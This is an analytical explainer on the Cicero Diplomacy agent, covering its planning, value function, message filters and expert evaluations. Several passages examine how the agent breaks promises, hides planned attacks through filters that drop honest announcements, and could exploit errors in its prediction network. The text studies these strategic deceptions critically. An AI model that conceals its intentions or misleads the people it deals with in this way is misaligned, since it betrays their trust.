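where *u*(*a*) is its expected score against the weighted combinations. With the earlier anchor of 80% for supporting and 20% for attacking, an attack has to be worth only 0.003 × ln 4, or about 0.4 percentage points of score, more than supporting. The attack in the example is worth 3 points more, so Cicero attacks, although only one person in five would. If Cicero had promised its support and the anchor had moved to 99% and 1%, the attack would need a lead of about 1.4 points. A promise therefore makes Cicero less likely to attack but does not rule it out.

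This low penalty also limits the damage from Russia's false thanks. If the anchor gives Belgium 85% and Norway 10%, Cicero keeps to Norway as long as it is worth at least about 0.6 points more than Belgium. When two moves are nearly equal in value, the choice still depends on the anchor, which a false message can change, so Brown and colleagues' claim that planning eliminates the weakness seems too strong.

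An honest reply should change Cicero's plan, and in a published example it does. Cicero, playing France, has asked England to end their fight. Brown and colleagues compare three replies:

- England agrees to leave the English Channel if the French fleet withdraws. Cicero predicts with 85% probability that England will go, withdraws its fleet and starts to move its armies away from the coast.
- England refuses and says it can't trust France. Cicero predicts an English attack with about 90% probability, keeps its armies on the coast and attacks Edinburgh with its fleet.
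- England agrees, but only if France moves its armies out of Kiel and Holland. Cicero withdraws the fleet and leaves the armies where they are, because moving them would expose both regions.

In the last case, an agent that only imitated people might have made the moves England asked for, according to the developer who gave the Stanford lecture.

Cicero's league games allowed only five minutes of negotiation per turn, and producing one message took 10 to 30 seconds, with a separate machine for each recipient. To save time, Cicero reused its intent for several messages if no new message had arrived. A machine also kept working when somebody other than its recipient wrote to Cicero, because constant interruptions could have kept Cicero from sending anything. Messages could therefore be slightly behind Cicero's other conversations.

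### Choosing what to propose to the recipient

For its own half of the intent, Cicero uses the action it currently plans to play. For the recipient's half, it picks the action that gives Cicero the highest expected score, assuming that Cicero plays its own planned action. It considers only actions the recipient might plausibly take, which are those with at least a tenth of the probability of the most likely action under both piKL's prediction for the recipient and the imitation intent model.

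The table uses invented numbers to show how this could work if Cicero were England writing to France. The highest probability is 50% under piKL and 60% under the imitation intent model, so an action needs at least 5% under piKL and 6% under the intent model.

| France's action | piKL | Imitation intent model | Cicero's expected score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hold all units | 50% | 60% | 14% | Qualifies |
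| Support England into Belgium | 20% | 25% | 16% | Chosen |
| Attack Italy by an unusual route | 29% | 5% | 17% | Too rare in human conversation |
| Leave Paris undefended | 1% | 10% | 22% | Too bad for France |

The piKL prediction allows for players who care mainly about their score, so it gives weight to moves that would benefit the recipient as well as moves that the conversation makes likely. Cicero can therefore suggest a better move than the one the recipient was planning. The imitation intent model keeps the proposal close to what a person might bring up at this point, which also keeps it close to the dialogue model's training data. If no action qualifies, Cicero uses the one that the imitation intent model rates most likely.

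Under this rule, Cicero proposes the support into Belgium because it is the best plausible outcome for England, although piKL gives it a lower probability than holding. Cicero doesn't estimate how a message would change the recipient's behaviour until later, when the value filter compares the finished messages.

The intent must also cover the turns up to the next movement turn, but Cicero doesn't plan these. The imitation intent model takes the orders for the current turn as given and predicts the most likely orders after them. Brown and colleagues skipped planning here to save time, and because they judged that choosing the best future moves mattered less when the future board is uncertain. So when Cicero discusses next year's attack, it describes what people usually plan in such positions, without using its planner to check whether the attack is a good idea.

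### A value function that never saw a word

The planner gets every estimate of expected score from the value function. Human games alone provided limited training data for this function, because the developers had only about 100,000 final results, and a final result is weak evidence of how good a position was several years earlier in the game. They produced more data through self-play, in which the program played all seven powers and submitted orders without any conversation.

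On each turn of self-play, the program computed a joint policy with a fixed penalty (λ = 0.03) for departing from an anchor policy, and looked one turn ahead to estimate each player's expected score. Training then moved the value function towards these estimates and the policy network towards the joint policy. The program drew the next orders from the joint policy. The anchor was a network that had learned to imitate human moves without seeing the dialogue. It stayed the same throughout, so the policy could not gradually drift away from human play.

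Leaving out conversation raises an obvious problem, because people who talk to each other also coordinate their moves. The developers used the fact that this coordination is visible in the moves themselves. If French and German orders often fit together in human games, a network that predicts both players' orders at once can learn this without reading what they wrote. The self-play algorithm, CoShar piKL, therefore applies one anchor to the joint action of all players:

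new π(*a*₁ … *a*₇) is proportional to τ(*a*₁ … *a*₇) × exp[sum over *i* of *Q*ᵢ(*a*ᵢ)/λ].

Seven players with 35 actions each can produce about 64 billion combinations, so the program used an approximation that sampled from them.

The joint anchor improved the value function for games in which the other players coordinate. Brown and colleagues tested agents with different value functions against six coordinated imitators. The agent using the joint version averaged 55%. An agent whose value function came from self-play that treated the players separately averaged 47%, and agents whose value functions were trained by imitation averaged 45% to 46%. Among programs that chose their moves independently, the joint version did worse than separate self-play, 22% against 26%. Cicero's opponents were people who talked to each other, so the joint version was the sensible choice. Cicero also scored lower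 in simulated games when its developers replaced this value function with one trained only on human games.

Cicero's value function does not take dialogue as input, so its estimates don't reflect whether Cicero has broken a promise. It gives the same value to two positions with the same board and recent orders, even if one of those orders broke a promise to an ally in only one of the positions. In the Stanford lecture, the developer gave this as the reason Cicero always writes from its true plan. A lie can win a region but lose an ally, and Cicero could estimate only the gain. A value function that included dialogue would have needed far more data.

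### How far a plan can pull the language from human usage

The reward from self-play affects Cicero's messages through the choice of intent, so it is worth asking how far that choice can move them from what people would write. Let *x* be the board and conversation, *z* an intent and *y* a message. The supplement to the Cicero paper uses the identity

*P*(*y* | *x*) = sum over *z* of *P*(*z* | *x*) × *P*(*y* | *x*, *z*).

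In other words, drawing an intent as a person would and then writing a message for it gives the same messages as imitating people directly. No term in the sum is negative, so the total is at least as large as the term for any one intent:

*P*(*y* | *x*) ≥ *P*(*z* | *x*) × *P*(*y* | *x*, *z*).

Dividing both sides by *P*(*y* | *x*) × *P*(*z* | *x*) gives

*P*(*y* | *x*, *z*) / *P*(*y* | *x*) ≤ 1 / *P*(*z* | *x*).

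The developers did not publish this bound, but it follows from their mathematical identity if the dialogue model and the imitation intent model are both accurate. If people in this situation would write from a certain plan a quarter of the time, giving Cicero that plan can make any message at most four times as likely as it is among people. The KL divergence from human messages is therefore at most ln 4, or about 1.4 nats.

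The planner can change which plans Cicero talks about, but it can't give the words new meanings. Cicero could learn a private code in which "I will hold in Munich" announces an attack on Burgundy only if people had written that sentence with an attack as their labelled intent, and the labelling was meant to remove such cases. With reward training, by contrast, Sullivan and Koller found no limit on drift. The comparison is not exact, because their measure puts human language first in the divergence and the bound here puts it second. A plan can still make common human messages almost impossible, which would be a large departure by their measure. This is often desirable for Cicero, since a player who plans to attack Belgium should not offer to support it.

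The bound is looser in practice than the example suggests, because an intent lists every order of two players, and the exact list may be rare even when the plan is ordinary. If nine independent orders each have a probability of 80%, their joint probability is only 13%, which allows a factor of 7.5. But if a message depends on only two of those orders, every intent that contains both counts towards the same message, and the relevant probability is that of the two orders together. Nucleus sampling also loosens the bound, because dropping up to 10% of the probability at each token can make a 20-token message about eight times as likely as the model's own probabilities imply.

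### Plans that people rarely announce

The bound is weakest for hostile plans. People who are about to attack a player seldom say so, and when they write something friendly instead, the intent model is supposed to label the message with the friendly plan. Few training messages therefore have an attack on the recipient as their intent. If only one human message in 1,000 has such an intent, the bound allows a message to be up to 1,000 times as likely as it is among people, which is hardly a limit. The assumption that the models are accurate is also least plausible here, because the dialogue model was trained on so few examples of such messages.

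When Cicero chooses an intent for a message, the recipient's action must be reasonably likely under the imitation intent model, but Cicero's own action need not be. If attacking France has a high enough value in the planner's calculations, the dialogue model receives the attack as part of its intent, even when it is writing to France. Brown and colleagues acknowledge that hostile actions sometimes produced intents unlike those in the training data, and that messages based on the true plan could reveal it to the victim.

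Both problems appear in a message from early testing that the developer showed in the Stanford lecture. Cicero, playing England, wrote to France: "We have hostile intentions towards you. You must be wiped from the board." It then asked for a croissant. The English was correct and the statement matched the plan, so this was not language drift. But hardly any player would have sent the message, and France would have defended itself if it had believed the threat. The developers added the value filter partly because of this message.

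## How candidate messages were filtered

The croissant message made sense and matched the plan, so only a check on its consequences could have stopped it. Most of the dialogue model's bad drafts had more ordinary faults. Brown and colleagues saw it contradict what it had told other players, mention moves that had never happened and discuss plans that were impossible on the board. Cicero sent about 130 messages per game, so if 1% were nonsense, about 73% of games would contain at least one. A player who receives such a message may look for a more reliable ally.

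The developers dealt with these errors by having the model write several drafts and rejecting the bad ones, a method other researchers had already used against toxic language. Cicero's filters check for messages that are nonsensical, conflict with its plan or would lower its score. A few simple rules catch insults, repetition and small talk about things Cicero has no information about.

### Learning to recognise nonsense

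The nonsense filter consists of 16 classifiers, networks that each estimate the probability that a message is nonsense. The developers made the huge number of bad messages needed for training by corrupting human ones. Each classifier learned to tell the original messages from one or more kinds of corrupted text. The table shows how often each kind of classifier rejected a draft in Cicero's games against people.

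| Corrupted text | How the developers made it | Classifiers | Drafts rejected by each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swapped names | Replace a power or region with another, so that "Move to Paris" becomes "Move to Picardy" | 3 | 0.8% to 5.5% |
| Missing context | Delete one to three earlier messages, so that the real message no longer follows from the conversation | 1 | 1.2% |
| Weak-model rewrites | Blank out half of the words and have a model fill the gaps without seeing the board or the conversation | 8 | 9.5% to 19.7% |
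| Weak-model messages | Have a model write the whole message after reading only 128 tokens of conversation | 1 | 18.1% |
| False reasons | Have the same weak model finish a sentence such as "I moved to the English Channel because..." | 1 | 18.8% |
| Wrong numbers | Rewrite messages that contain numbers from 2 to 18 | 1 | 4.8% |
| Wrong negations | Rewrite messages that contain words such as "can't" or "won't" | 1 | 7.6% |

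The weak models were useful because they wrote fluent English without the information they needed. If the two regions are blanked out of "I'll support Belgium to Holland", a model without access to the board might fill in Munich and Burgundy. The result is grammatical and sounds like Diplomacy, so a classifier can reliably reject it only by comparing it with the position and the conversation.

The filters in the last three rows of the table target particular weaknesses of the dialogue model. The model was poor at explaining the reasons for a complicated set of moves, and it often miscounted units or regions by one or two. Few human messages contain numbers, so a general classifier would have been trained on few examples of such errors.

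### One flag is enough

Each of the 16 classifiers has its own threshold, and the filter rejects a draft if any classifier gives a probability of nonsense above its threshold. A majority vote would have missed errors that only one specialized classifier detects. For example, if a draft says that Turkey has five centers when it has six, the classifier trained on wrong numbers may be the only one to flag it.

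Every added classifier can also reject good messages. To find a reasonable balance, Brown and colleagues tried random combinations of thresholds on 1,448 messages that experts had labelled as sensible or not. The combination they chose rejected 63% of these messages. The experts had called only 24% of them nonsense, so the filter discarded many sensible messages too.

In the live games, the filter rejected 52.8% of drafts, so the model had to write about 2.1 drafts on average for one to pass. The 16 classifiers' individual rejection rates add up to 182%, so a rejected draft triggered between three and four classifiers on average. If their rejections had been independent, the classifiers would together have rejected about 86% of drafts.

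A filter this strict could easily have pushed Cicero toward dull messages such as "Ok", because a message that names four regions gives a classifier four chances to find a mistake. The developers compared their classifiers with a simpler filter that rejects any message containing a token to which the dialogue model assigns too low a probability. When they set the simpler filter to catch most of the nonsense, the messages that passed were shorter and mentioned fewer units, regions and numbers. Most of the classifiers trained on weak-model rewrites did not have this effect. With all 16 classifiers in use, the median length of the remaining messages fell by 7.3%, or by 1.7% among messages of at least 30 characters.

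The filter still missed some obvious errors. In a test game against one of the developers, Cicero played Austria and asked Italy to move an army into Venice. After Italy agreed, Cicero wrote that it was "not a fan of the move to Venice", and Italy pointed out that the idea had been Cicero's. The classifiers may have had few clear examples of this mistake, because a model that rewrites messages without access to the conversation contradicts earlier messages only by chance.

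*AutoReply* (2022), a later paper on Diplomacy, detects nonsense without training separate classifiers. It uses the dialogue model itself to estimate how likely certain replies to a message would be. For example, if England offers support from a fleet it doesn't have, a reply that questions the offer should become more probable. The lie score similarly measured how likely accusations were as replies. Starting from a small set of labelled messages, *AutoReply* automatically searches for replies that distinguish nonsense from sense. These replies worked much better than handwritten ones and about as well as large trained classifiers.

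### Checking a draft against Cicero's own plan

The dialogue model receives Cicero's plan as part of its input, but its drafts sometimes contradict that plan, even when they make sense on the board. The intent-correspondence filter looks for such drafts by checking whether a reader would find Cicero's planned action less likely after reading the message.

An action-prediction network estimates the probability of Cicero's planned action for the current turn twice, once from the conversation so far and once with the draft added at the end. The filter then computes

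change = *P*(planned action | conversation and draft) − *P*(planned action | conversation)

and rejects the draft if the change is below −0.005. Brown and colleagues describe the measure only in words, and this formula takes it to be a plain difference between two probabilities.

Suppose Cicero plays Germany and plans to attack Burgundy, and the network gives its planned action a probability of 30%. If the draft "I will hold in Munich" lowers this to 10%, the change is −0.20 and the filter rejects the draft. If "Good luck this turn" lowers it to 29.8%, the change is −0.002 and the draft passes. A draft that announces the attack raises the probability and also passes, since this filter doesn't test whether revealing the plan is wise.

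A cut-off of half a percentage point is very strict. The developers chose it using 1,013 messages from games that an early version of Cicero played against people. Experts had found that only 20 of them, or 2%, did not match the plan. In the later league games, the filter rejected 18.8% of drafts, so most of the rejected drafts probably did not contradict the plan outright.

If the network initially gives the planned action a probability below 0.5%, no message can lower it by 0.5 percentage points, so even a flat denial would pass the filter. This could happen with a surprise attack, and such low probabilities may be fairly common because an action includes orders for every unit. In these cases, the training labels are the main protection against a false promise.

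The filter checks only Cicero's own action in the current turn. A draft can therefore pass even if it misstates the move Cicero is seeking from the recipient or Cicero's own expected moves for next year.

### Estimating what a message would cost

The value filter was the developers' answer to drafts that revealed too much. Brown and colleagues compare the problem to rock-paper-scissors, where a player who intends to play rock should not announce it. The filter scores each of eight drafts in three steps:

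1. The imitation network predicts the players' actions again, as if Cicero had just sent the draft. This gives a new anchor policy.
2. Starting from this anchor policy, piKL predicts how the recipient would now play.
3. The value function estimates Cicero's expected score if Cicero plays its planned action against that prediction.

In the last step, the recipient can respond only to what the conversation suggests, because a real opponent wouldn't know the exact action Cicero has chosen.

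The filter removes drafts only when the choice between them seems to matter. The highest of the eight values must exceed the lowest by at least 0.7 percentage points of score or be at least 1.1 times as large. The second condition is easier to meet when the lowest value is below 7%, so it matters for a player who is doing badly. If the lowest value is 2%, for example, a highest value of 2.2% is enough. The developers set these limits so that the filter would apply to roughly 15% of messages. When it applies, it drops the three lowest-valued drafts, and Cicero picks one of the other five at random.

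In the table's invented example, Cicero plays England, plans to move a fleet into the English Channel, and is writing to France. Its expected score is 15% if France leaves the Channel alone and 11% if France defends it.

| Draft to France | Chance that France defends | Cicero's expected score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I'm moving into the Channel this turn." | 80% | 11.8% | Dropped |
| "You should keep a fleet at home." | 70% | 12.2% | Dropped |
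| "Where is your fleet going?" | 60% | 12.6% | Dropped |
| "Have you heard from Italy?" | 55% | 12.8% | Kept |
| "What did Germany tell you?" | 50% | 13.0% | Kept |
| "Germany looks strong this year." | 45% | 13.2% | Kept |
| "Are you taking Burgundy?" | 40% | 13.4% | Kept |
| "Good luck against Germany!" | 35% | 13.6% | Kept |

The first value is 0.2 × 15% + 0.8 × 11% = 11.8%, and the others are calculated the same way. The highest and lowest values differ by 1.8 points, so the filter applies and keeps the five best drafts, each with a 20% chance of being sent. The average expected score rises from about 12.8% for all eight drafts to 13.2% for those five. Always sending the best draft would have raised it to 13.6%, but the developers wanted to prevent the worst blunders without restricting what Cicero could say more than necessary.

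"I'll stay out of the Channel" might have scored higher than any of these drafts, because France would probably have sent its fleet elsewhere. But the intent-correspondence filter should reject it because it contradicts Cicero's plan. The value filter drops the honest announcement, so together the two filters tend to leave messages about something else. The developer who gave the Stanford lecture said that if Cicero was going to attack somebody, the team wanted it to send something bland or nothing at all, without necessarily telling an outright lie. As the supplement describes it, though, the value filter compares drafts only with one another, so it can't detect when sending nothing would be better than sending any of the eight.

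### Why a message counts only through the recipient's moves

If the developers had ranked drafts with a network trained to predict Cicero's final score directly from the board and the conversation, that network could have confused cause and effect, as the imitation network did with Russia's false thanks. Players with a reliable ally often thank that ally, so the network might have given a high score to "Thanks for your support!" even when nobody had offered support.

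In the value filter, a draft can raise Cicero's expected score only by changing the recipient's predicted moves. The imitation network may overestimate how much a draft changes those moves, but piKL then lowers the probability of moves that would clearly hurt the recipient, such as France leaving Paris empty. Brown and colleagues claim only that this partly solves the problem.

Because the filter measures only a message's effect on the recipient's moves in the current turn, it also misses later and indirect effects. A friendly message may make an ally more loyal two years later, and the recipient of a threat may discuss it with another player. In a commentary on Cicero, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus notes that a human player might reason that a threatened Germany will either give in or form a defensive alliance with Russia, and that Cicero plays without representing such thoughts directly.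 The value filter comes closest to this kind of reasoning. It can predict that Germany will defend itself after a threat, but not that Germany will discuss the threat with Russia.

### Rules for insults, repetition and small talk

The developers wrote rules to catch simpler faults. They measured how often each rule rejected a message in a sample of 1,330 unfiltered drafts from Cicero's first 15 official games.

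| Rule | What it rejects | Drafts rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Repetition | An exact copy of a message Cicero has already sent that turn | 3.8% |
| Short messages | Fewer than 20 characters, if this is the first message to that player in the turn or follows another short one | 10.0% |
| Ungrounded topics | About 100 words and phrases, such as "timezone" and "previous game" | 0.8% |
| Offensive or rude language | Words and phrases from lists | 0.3% |
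| Formatting and other | Web and email addresses, common names, imitations of the website's automatic messages | 1.1% |

Of the drafts, 84.5% passed every rule. The rule against short messages rejected the most drafts. The developers added it because one dull message tends to lead to another. It still allows "ok" as a reply to a detailed proposal, as long as Cicero's previous message to that player in the turn was longer.

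Human players often mention their families, their other games or problems with the website. The dialogue model learned to do the same, but Cicero has no family and no information about other games, so anything it writes about them is invented. To block such messages, the developers collected forbidden phrases by reading messages from games Cicero had played against itself.

Ordinary toxicity classifiers would not have worked because messages like "Let's attack France" and "Why did you stab me?" are acceptable in Diplomacy. Brown and colleagues started with a public list of offensive words and added hostile phrases from the training messages. They also gave the dialogue model an aggressive message followed by an opening such as "He's such a...", and added the insults it produced to the list. The model seldom wrote anything offensive during normal play, but a hostile player could easily provoke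 it. The supplement reports 3 offensive drafts from the sample in its text and 4 offensive or rude ones in its table.

### Deciding whether to write at all

Cicero uses filters to choose among drafts after it has decided to write to another player. A separate model, the message scheduler, makes that decision and was also trained on human games. For each of the other six players, it predicts how long a person would wait before writing to that player, or whether the person would write again that turn.

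The training data for this task is incomplete, because a message to one player reveals little about when the sender would have written to the others. If Austria writes to Italy after 40 seconds, the correct answer for Italy is 40 seconds, but for the other five players the developers know only that Austria waited at least that long. If Austria sends and receives no more messages that turn, the correct answer for all six is "never".

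The predicted waiting times were unreliable. The website had not recorded when turns began and ended, so the model couldn't learn how people behave as a deadline approaches, and it often scheduled messages just before or even after the deadline. During play, Cicero therefore used the scheduler only to decide whether to write. It wrote unless the scheduler gave "never" a probability of at least 75%, and it sent the message after 15 seconds or when planning and writing were finished, whichever was later. The developers chose the 75% threshold using only 59 examples in which people had judged whether an incoming message needed a reply. The scheduler's decisions matched theirs in 92% of cases.

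The scheduler's input includes the board and the conversation but not Cicero's intent. Leaving out the intent made it easier to run the parts of the program in parallel, but the scheduler could then miss an obvious reason to write. For example, if Cicero needs French support to take Belgium and France has said nothing, the board and the conversation may not show that a message is urgent. Imitating average players would also have made Cicero too quiet, since the top 5% of players sent almost 2.5 times as many messages per turn as the average.

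The developers therefore added two rules that made Cicero start more conversations:

- In the first two game years, it tries to write to every other player at the start of each turn.
- In any turn, it tries to write to a player if its first intent has one of them supporting or convoying the other, or both attacking the same opponent.

After the first two years, the rule about joint plans applied to at least one player in 65.5% of turns but accounted for less than about 16% of messages. This rule brings some information about the intent back into the decision, but only for cooperation. Neither rule makes Cicero stay quiet because it is about to attack somebody.

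### Whether choosing drafts by value is training for reward

The value filter selects words by their expected effect on Cicero's score. Meta AI said the filters were meant partly to "maximize value", which sounds a lot like the reward training that the design was supposed to avoid. In selecting words this way, the value filter resembles the systems in *Multi-agent Communication meets Natural Language* that re-ranked the output of an unchanged captioning model.

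Rejecting a draft doesn't change the dialogue model's weights, so given the same conversation, the model would write the same drafts with the same probabilities. The network that predicts the recipient's response doesn't change either, so the two can't develop a private code. A message scores well only if this network, trained on human games, predicts a helpful response from a human reader.

It is also possible to work out how far selection can move Cicero's messages from what the dialogue model would write on its own. The developers published no such figures, but they follow from the filter's design and the rejection rates. When the value filter applies, each of the eight drafts has at most a one-in-five chance of being sent, instead of one in eight. No message can therefore become more than 8/5 = 1.6 times as likely as before, and the KL divergence from the unfiltered messages is at most

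ln 1.6 = 0.47 nats.

If the eight values are all different, the divergence is about 0.25 nats. Because the filter applies to only about 15% of messages, the limit averaged over all messages is about 0.07 nats. If Cicero had always sent the best of eight drafts, a message could have become up to eight times as likely. The limit for a filtered message would then have risen to ln 8, or about 2.1 nats.

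Even a filter this weak can remove rare blunders. Suppose one draft in ten reveals a planned attack, and these drafts always have the lowest values. Eight drafts will seldom include more than three of these, so the filter usually drops them all, and the chance of sending one falls from 10% to about 0.1%. If half of all drafts reveal the attack, there are often too many to drop, and the chance falls only from 50% to about 24%. The filter therefore works best when the dialogue model already writes mostly harmless messages.

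The nonsense filter changes the distribution of messages more, even though it doesn't use the score. If a filter passes a share *q* of drafts, the messages that pass have a KL divergence of −ln *q* from the unfiltered ones. With 47.2% passing, the divergence is about 0.75 nats if the pass rate is about the same in every position. The classifiers were trained to favor human text over corrupted text, so the filter should mostly bring Cicero's messages closer to human language.

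If the filters rejected drafts independently, about 32% would pass the nonsense filter, the intent-correspondence filter and the rules. With the value filter added, filtering could make a message at most about 4.9 times as likely as under the dialogue model alone, a limit of 1.6 nats. The choice of intent can have a much larger effect than filtering when the plan is one people rarely announce.

These limits apply to single messages, but small preferences can add up over a game. Cicero sends about 130 messages, so the value filter might apply to 20 of them and steer conversations away from Cicero's attacks each time. That could change which subjects Cicero brings up without changing what its words mean. The selection could also favour drafts that exploit mistakes in the prediction network, such as false thanks that make a concession look likely. But the filter compares only eight drafts and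 keeps five, which leaves little room to find such mistakes.

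## What expert ratings of single messages showed

Calculations can limit how far Cicero's plans and filters move its messages from human ones, but only people who know Diplomacy can judge whether a message is good. The developers had such people rate messages to test the dialogue model, the style prompts and the main filters. The raters mostly judged messages one at a time, so these tests can show whether a part of Cicero improved its messages, but not whether better messages won games.

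### What the board and the plan added

Brown and colleagues compared three versions of the dialogue model. One received only the conversation, another also received the game state, and the third, which Cicero used, received both and an intent. Each version wrote messages for 126 situations from human games, with no filter to remove bad ones. Two expert players marked whether each message was consistent with the game state, consistent with the plan, and notably good compared with what an average person would write. The numbers in brackets are message counts calculated from the published percentages.

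| What the model read | Consistent with state | Consistent with plan | High quality | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation only | 61.9% (78) | 76.2% (96) | 20.6% (26) | 8.02 |
| + game state | 84.1% (106) | 83.3% (105) | 29.4% (37) | 7.94 |
| + intent | 87.3% (110) | 92.9% (117) | 37.3% (47) | 7.70 |

The game state made by far the biggest difference to whether messages fitted the board. Adding intents mainly helped messages fit the plan, and the number that conflicted with it fell from 21 to 9. Chance would seldom produce a gap that large in samples of 126, but it could easily explain the 4 extra messages that fitted the board, and perhaps also the 10 extra high-quality messages. Brown and colleagues expected intents to reduce talk of impossible moves because the planner supplies only legal orders, but these ratings support that only weakly.

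The model that was given only the conversation had no access to the plan, but 76% of its messages were consistent with it, because many messages, such as "What did Italy tell you?", don't conflict with any plan. The other 30 messages were inconsistent, and adding the game state and the intent reduced that number to 9.

The experts rated 37% of Cicero's messages as high quality, meaning notably good. They rated no human messages in this test, so we can't tell whether 37% is low compared with what people write.

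Both experts co-wrote the paper. According to Brown and colleagues, they knew that a model had written every message but not which model. This partly protects the comparison from bias, although a message that names the planned moves exactly would be easy to attribute. The experts also picked the 126 situations for their "interestingness". Interesting positions probably give a model more chances to make mistakes, so the error rates may not be typical of a whole game. Such positions may also favour a model that has access to the board and the plan, since there is more to discuss. Brown and colleagues don't report how often the two raters agreed.

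### What perplexity adds

Perplexity needs no raters. It measures how well a model predicts messages that people really wrote, here the 20,563 messages that the developers had kept out of training. For *N* tokens,

perplexity = exp[−(1/*N*) × sum over *k* of ln *p*(*y*ₖ)],

where *p*(*y*ₖ) is the probability the model gave to the token the person used. A perplexity of 8 means that the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it had to choose among eight equally likely tokens. In the earlier example of "Support Munich", the model without the plan gave the two words probabilities of 0.5 and 0.2, for a perplexity of about 3.2. With the plan, the probabilities were 0.5 and 0.8, and the perplexity falls to about 1.6.

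The differences in perplexity are small, but they multiply over a message. Lowering perplexity from 7.94 to 7.70 makes a typical 20-token human message about 1.8 times as probable. Lowering it from 8.02 to 7.94 makes the message only about 1.2 times as probable, although this was the step that corrected 28 messages about the board. Perplexity is a poor guide to the errors that players notice, because most words in a message don't depend on the position, but a single wrong region can turn the whole message into nonsense.

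The intent model inferred each label after reading the message that the dialogue model had to predict, so the input already contained some information about that message. This could also explain the gain from intents. The lower perplexity shows that the dialogue model uses its intents, which it had to do for the planner to control it. Only the experts' ratings are evidence of whether it wrote better messages.

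### Better opening messages

The developers tested the expert-written style prompts on 121 pairs of messages. In each pair, one message was written with the prompts and the other without. Participants saw each pair in random order and could pick either message or neither. They preferred the prompted message in 73% of cases, or about 88 pairs. Even if they had preferred the unprompted message in the other 33 pairs, the result would be too lopsided to be explained by chance.

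This is the clearest result among the ratings, though it concerns only the first message Cicero sends in a game. That message may matter especially. *Human Evaluation of Conversations is an Open Problem* (2022), which compares ways of rating dialogue programs, cites psychological research in which early impressions had more weight in people's overall judgments (the primacy effect), though the most recent impressions can have extra weight too. But the participants rating these messages chose the one they liked better, and a Diplomacy player who likes a message may still attack its sender.

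### The price of catching nonsense

The developers had to weigh the nonsense filter's recall, the share of nonsense it catches, against its flag rate, the share of all messages it rejects. Brown and colleagues report a recall of 90.2% and a flag rate of 63.2% on the tuning set, the 1,448 messages the developers used to choose the thresholds. The experts had called 348 of these messages nonsense, and the filter caught about 314 of them (0.902 × 348). It rejected about 915 messages in total (0.632 × 1,448), of which about 601 were sensible.

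| Experts' label | Rejected | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nonsense | 314 | 34 | 348 |
| Sensible | 601 | 499 | 1,100 |
| All | 915 | 533 | 1,448 |

The filter reduced nonsense from 24% of the messages to about 6% of those that passed. It also rejected 55% of the sensible messages, which made up about two-thirds of everything it rejected.

A rejected draft does little harm by itself, because the dialogue model can write another. At this flag rate it needs 2.7 drafts on average for each one that passes. The filter would do more harm if it kept rejecting the same kind of sensible message, such as long and detailed proposals. Message length suggests that this was not a big problem, since the median fell by 7.3% overall but by only 1.7% among messages of at least 30 characters. The filter let through a somewhat larger share of very short messages without shortening the others much. But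 a proposal for an unusual attack can be as long as one for a routine support, and classifiers that learned to favour typical human text might reject the unusual proposal more often. The developers counted units, regions and numbers in the messages that passed, but not unusual plans.

The recall of 90.2% also somewhat overstates the filter's performance, because the developers had chosen the thresholds to do well on those same messages. Brown and colleagues report that on a separate set of 362 messages, 96 of them nonsense, the filter caught 83% of the nonsense and missed about 16 messages. They don't give the flag rate for this set, but if the filter again rejected 55% of the sensible messages, about 12% of the messages that passed would have been nonsense, twice the share in the tuning set.

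Cicero sends about 130 messages per game, so 6% to 12% would mean roughly 8 to 15 nonsensical messages per game. Brown and colleagues write that Cicero "occasionally" sent messages with errors of this kind, which sounds like fewer. Its drafts may have improved by the time of the league games. The experts called only 15% of the messages nonsense in a third set, which contained 1,457 messages from league games played before the final version of Cicero joined. If the filter caught 83% of the nonsense and rejected sensible messages at the same rate as before, about 6% of the messages that passed would be nonsense.

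Experts can also find errors that opponents would miss in a five-minute turn. *AutoReply* gives the example of Germany telling England it will move a fleet to the Helgoland Bight so that it can take Belgium. The sentence is fluent and the move is legal, but a novice might not realise that the move doesn't help Germany take Belgium. Even experts took a long time to label such messages, because they had to follow both the changing board and the conversation. If they overlooked some errors, a few of the 601 "sensible" messages should have been rejected.

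Training a classifier directly on labelled nonsense didn't remove the trade-off between catching nonsense and keeping sensible messages. For *AutoReply*, members of the authors' lab labelled 5,885 messages that simpler Diplomacy programs had written while playing each other, and called 12% of them nonsense. A large classifier trained mainly on 561 nonsensical and 561 sensible messages from this set caught 73% of the nonsense in the test portion, but only 25% of the messages it flagged were nonsense. By the same arithmetic as before, it rejected about 29% of the sensible messages. That is a smaller share than Cicero's filter rejected, but the classifier also caught a smaller share of the nonsense. Both filters rejected many more sensible messages than nonsensical ones, though the two sets of messages differ too much to rank the methods.

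### Looking for contradictions that were rare

The intent-correspondence filter had less to find, since only 20 of its 1,013 test messages contradicted the intent. Brown and colleagues report that it caught 65% of these, or 13, but also rejected 24% of the others, or about 238. Only about 1 in 20 rejected messages therefore contradicted the intent. Filtering reduced the share of messages that did so from 2% to about 0.9%.

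In the main article, the 24% is a share of all messages, but in the supplement it is a share of only those without a mismatch. The difference hardly matters here, since on the supplement's reading the filter would have rejected about 243 messages instead of 251.

The small number of mismatches matters more. With only 20, each one changes the recall by 5 percentage points, and the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 43% to 82%. The developers also chose the cut-off using the same messages, so the filter may do worse on new ones. They also found that, whatever the cut-off, the filter's measure ranks a random mismatch as more suspicious than a random other message about 78% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Because the measure is that weak and mismatches are rare, the filter must reject many good messages to catch most of the mismatches.

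The developers argue that the good messages the filter rejected would have added little. A Diplomacy expert examined the filter's rejections in five games that Cicero played against itself. The expert agreed that most were not clear contradictions, but described them as bad dialogue or "generic waffle" and thought the remaining conversation was better. The expert also found no case where the filter had blocked a contradiction that would have helped Cicero, such as a lie. This is one person's opinion, and it didn't come from a blind comparison. Waffle can also have a purpose in Diplomacy, where a friendly message with no plan in it may reassure an ally, and games among copies of Cicero are a poor test of that effect.

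### A modest preference for the value filter's choices

Brown and colleagues had experts compare messages the value filter had accepted with messages it had rejected, in 127 scenarios where the filter would have applied. The experts preferred the accepted message 62% of the time. According to the supplement, that figure excludes ties, but the supplement doesn't give their number. The reported significance level (*p* < 0.05) implies that the experts had a preference in at least about 70 pairs, assuming a standard two-sided test. The experts therefore preferred the accepted message in somewhere between a third and 62% of all scenarios.

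The predicted scores agree with expert judgment only somewhat more often than chance. The effect on an average game should be small. The filter applies to about 15% of the 130 or so messages Cicero sends per game and removes three of every eight drafts, so it replaces about 7 messages that Cicero would otherwise have sent. If experts prefer the replacement 62% of the time, the filter improves 4 or 5 of these messages and makes about 3 worse.

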